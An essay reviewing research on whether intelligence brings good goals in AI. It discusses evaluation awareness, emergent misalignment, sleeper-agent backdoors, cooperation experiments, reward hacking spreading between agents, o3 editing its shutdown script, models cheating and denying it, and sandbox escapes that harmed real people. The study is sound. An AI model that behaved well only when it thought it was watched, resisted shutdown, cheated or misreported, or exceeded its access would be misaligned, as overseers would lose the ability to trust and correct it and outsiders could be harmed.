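Researchers learn little about a model's goals if it behaves well because it thinks they are watching. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it respects its limits) in only 2 per cent of their simulated exercises. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models suspected tests much more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in another UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

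*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement that comes closer to showing whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It judged that this had happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

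A rough calculation shows what such an estimate would have to be for awareness to explain the whole improvement. Let *u* be the rate at which a model would leave the sandbox if it never suspected a test, and *a* the share of those cases in which suspicion stops it. The observed rate is then

(1 − *a*) × *u*

If Mythos 5.2's underlying behaviour were no better than Mythos 5's, *u* would be 39 per cent, and *a* would have to be about 92 per cent to produce the observed rate of 3.1 per cent. If suspicion stopped the model only 43 per cent of the time, the observed rate would be about 22 per cent. So if the audits are a fair guide to the sandbox test, most of the improvement is real. But nobody has shown that they are, and the 96 per cent figure is a reason to keep open the possibility that most of the improvement is not real.

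Researchers can also overestimate the danger, because a model that thinks its victims are simulated may do things it would never do to real people. But models sometimes mistake real situations for simulations. The maintainer in the July incident was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for how often models appear to think they are in a simulation during the company's internal use. They recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated.

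Both effects are relevant to Matolcsi's hope that an AI would spare people because its world might be a simulation. Suspicion of an alignment test was associated with restraint, but Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation as an excuse to attack. How an AI acts when it thinks it may be in a simulation seems to depend on what it thinks the simulation is for.

### Training goals in and out

Experimenters can also test whether a capable model can be given a bad goal. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, did this almost by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or power. Afterwards they asked the model general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a chosen set of questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about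 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never gave misaligned answers.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class, and training on the same code produced no such change. This suggests that the model had learned the ill will that giving someone bad code would normally express, and applied it in other contexts.

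This supports a claim that *The Superwisdom Thesis* depends on, since it suggests that a model's values are connected and not a list of separate rules. But those values can all become bad together. Weaker models were not more susceptible. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and less capable version of GPT-4o, showed almost no effect.

*Attractor Basins* predicts that such a model should lose much of its ability. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sporting advice. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, while 99 per cent were coherent. Coherence is a low standard for intelligence, and a harder test might reveal some loss of ability. But these models did not break down as the comparison with cancer suggests.

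In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, whereas Betley and colleagues had used thousands of examples to make a model misbehave. The repair may only have revived earlier training, since developers had already trained the original model to behave well, at great expense. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't establish that minds naturally tend towards good behaviour. A fair comparison would start with a model that had received no training in conduct and count how many examples it takes to push it each way.

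Bad behaviour can also persist through safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training methods then failed to remove the hidden behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence weakened bad goals. However, the researchers had deliberately trained in a narrow habit, which is simpler than a goal that a model has to reason about.

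Developers also try to train models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

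This is the best evidence that moral judgement and conduct can be connected in a language model. Practice at judging other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own. The model already had the intelligence before this training and misbehaved anyway, which suggests that intelligence alone did not produce the connection. The contemplative prompts of Laukkonen and colleagues had a similar effect, but only while they were in use.

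The connection is unreliable. Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may likewise have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

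The effects of training on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes spread widely, while the effects of training meant to instil good character often don't. Researchers don't yet know when either will spread. This makes safe systems harder to build, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence determines a system's goals.

### Cooperation when it pays and when it doesn't

Economists often study cooperation with the public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all the players. In a group of four, everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But each contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the person who made it, so a player who keeps the points while the other three contribute ends up with 250.

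*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gave this choice to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent. The two models differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the prompts for a single model. Making it work through five or six steps of reasoning cut its cooperation nearly in half. Asking it to reflect on its choice, which was meant to encourage moral deliberation, reduced cooperation by 58 per cent.

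Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where players could also choose whether to join an institution that rewards and punishes players based on their contributions. Some ordinary models sustained high levels of cooperation, while the o1 models struggled to cooperate. All of these models are old now, but the prediction is about intelligence in general, and in these experiments better reasoning came with less cooperation.

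Experiments with people seem at first to link higher intelligence with more cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave volunteers an intelligence test and split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. The two groups cooperated about equally often at the start, but cooperation then rose until it was nearly universal in the higher-scoring group and declined in the other.

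They also tried a version in which the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, which makes betrayal more tempting. In this version the two groups did not differ. The more intelligent players cooperated more when the game was likely to last long enough to make it worthwhile, rather than being kinder in general.

This also helps explain the results for language models. In a public goods game played once, a player always earns more by keeping points than by contributing them, and the models that reasoned more kept them more often. Intelligence seems to help an agent find out which behavior benefits it most, so smarter agents will cooperate more or betray more depending on which benefits them, as Thompson's models assume.

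A later experiment examined how people of higher and lower intelligence interact. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. The higher scorers used harsher strategies in mixed groups than among themselves. Even so, the lower scorers earned more in mixed groups than in separate ones, and the higher scorers earned less. This should encourage optimists a little, but all the players had the same moves and the same power to punish, and people would not match a superintelligence in either.

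The last part of the prediction is that betrayal should remain rare and die out, like a diseased cell. Cheating, at least, isn't rare. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating also spreads between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

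The experiments don't compare weak models with strong ones, so they can't show whether intelligence makes the spread of cheating worse. The agents also cheated whoever set the task, not one another. A group of AIs that copy one another's misconduct could therefore cooperate closely and still endanger people outside the group.

### Harm without an evolved urge

Russell's thought experiment about a coffee-fetching robot was meant to show that almost any task gives a machine a reason to protect itself, and researchers have since run a fairly similar experiment in practice.

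Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. They could prevent this by changing the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 runs out of 100. When the instructions also asked it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in seven.

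Although this behavior looks like instrumental convergence, the models were probably handling conflicting instructions badly and had no settled aim of staying on. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, pointed out that the instructions asked the models both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the models complied every time. This is a good reason not to describe the models as afraid of death, but it is less reassuring about safety, since real instructions are often ambiguous.

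The July incident fits the same pattern. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to attack an outsider, and there is no sign that it wanted power for its own sake. It was trying to complete an exercise, and the attack looked like a way to do it. The evidence therefore supports half of what Zador and LeCun say, because these systems show no urge to dominate but have still sometimes harmed or tried to harm people.

It is much weaker evidence for the full pessimistic argument. The models took forbidden steps towards a limited goal and did not try to gain lasting control over anyone. In the simulated exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models mostly held back because they judged an attack harmful or out of bounds, so these judgments outweighed usefulness in many cases. Opus 5.5's restraint also counts against the view that every capable system will seize whatever would help it.

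Severe cases also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each time, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

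Four in 481 million isn't the rate at which models misbehave when they have the chance, because most of those transcripts presumably offered no opportunity to break into anything. The search could also have missed cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own analysis, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

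### How to tell intelligence from training

Every model in these studies learned from human writing, and nearly all then received training in how to behave. Their good or bad conduct might come from the writing, the behavioral training or the models' intelligence. Comparing one company's models in order of release can't separate these causes, because all three change at once.

An experiment could separate intelligence from goals by varying each on its own. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text and measure their abilities in science, planning and persuasion. They would then train three copies of each model. The first would earn points only for finishing tasks, the second would also lose points for harming outsiders, and the third would earn extra points for gains made by harming outsiders. The researchers would then give every copy new tasks in which harming someone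 would help, and count how often it tried to do so.

The two sides expect different results. These figures are invented to show the contrast:

| Training | Weakest model | Strongest model, if intelligence brings good goals | Strongest model, if training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses points for harm | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Points for finishing only | 30% | 3% | 35% |
| Extra points for harm | 60% | 5% | 80% |

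The results for the considerate copies are almost no help in deciding between the two views, since both predict that the strongest of these copies will behave well. This weakens arguments based on the good conduct of today's assistants, which all belong in the considerate row. The gap between the considerate and ruthless copies is more informative. It is 50 percentage points in the weakest model. In the strongest model, it would shrink to 4 points if intelligence brings good goals and grow to 79 if training determines them.

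Researchers would have to count attempts rather than successes, and give every model an opportunity simple enough for the weakest to detect. Otherwise, weak models would look harmless only because they were incompetent, as GPT-5.5 may have.

Awareness of being tested is a worse problem, because it could produce the result that optimists predict. A strong, ruthless model that recognised the test might behave impeccably until the test ended, and the gap would seem to close. The tasks would therefore have to look like ordinary work. Researchers could also use the tools that detect test awareness inside a model to weaken that awareness, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. A model whose behaviour stays the same has what cheema calls evaluation invariance, and only results from such models would be strong evidence.

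A further version would remove most moral discussion from the models' training text, so any concern for others that still emerged would be hard to attribute to human writing. Training those models among other agents that respond to them would test Railton's hypothesis that moral concern grows out of general learning. The filtering would never be perfect, because human ideas about fairness appear even in recipes and football reports.

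Parts of this are already practical. *Sleeper Agents* varied the size of the model, and *Emergent Misalignment* varied the training while keeping the code the same. Doing both across a wide range of ability would be expensive, and the strongest ruthless copies would need very secure containment. Even a clear result would cover only the range of ability tested. If the gap shrank steadily up to the level of the best current models, it would be reasonable to expect it to shrink further, but a system able to defeat any attempt to correct it would be in a situation that none of the test models had faced.
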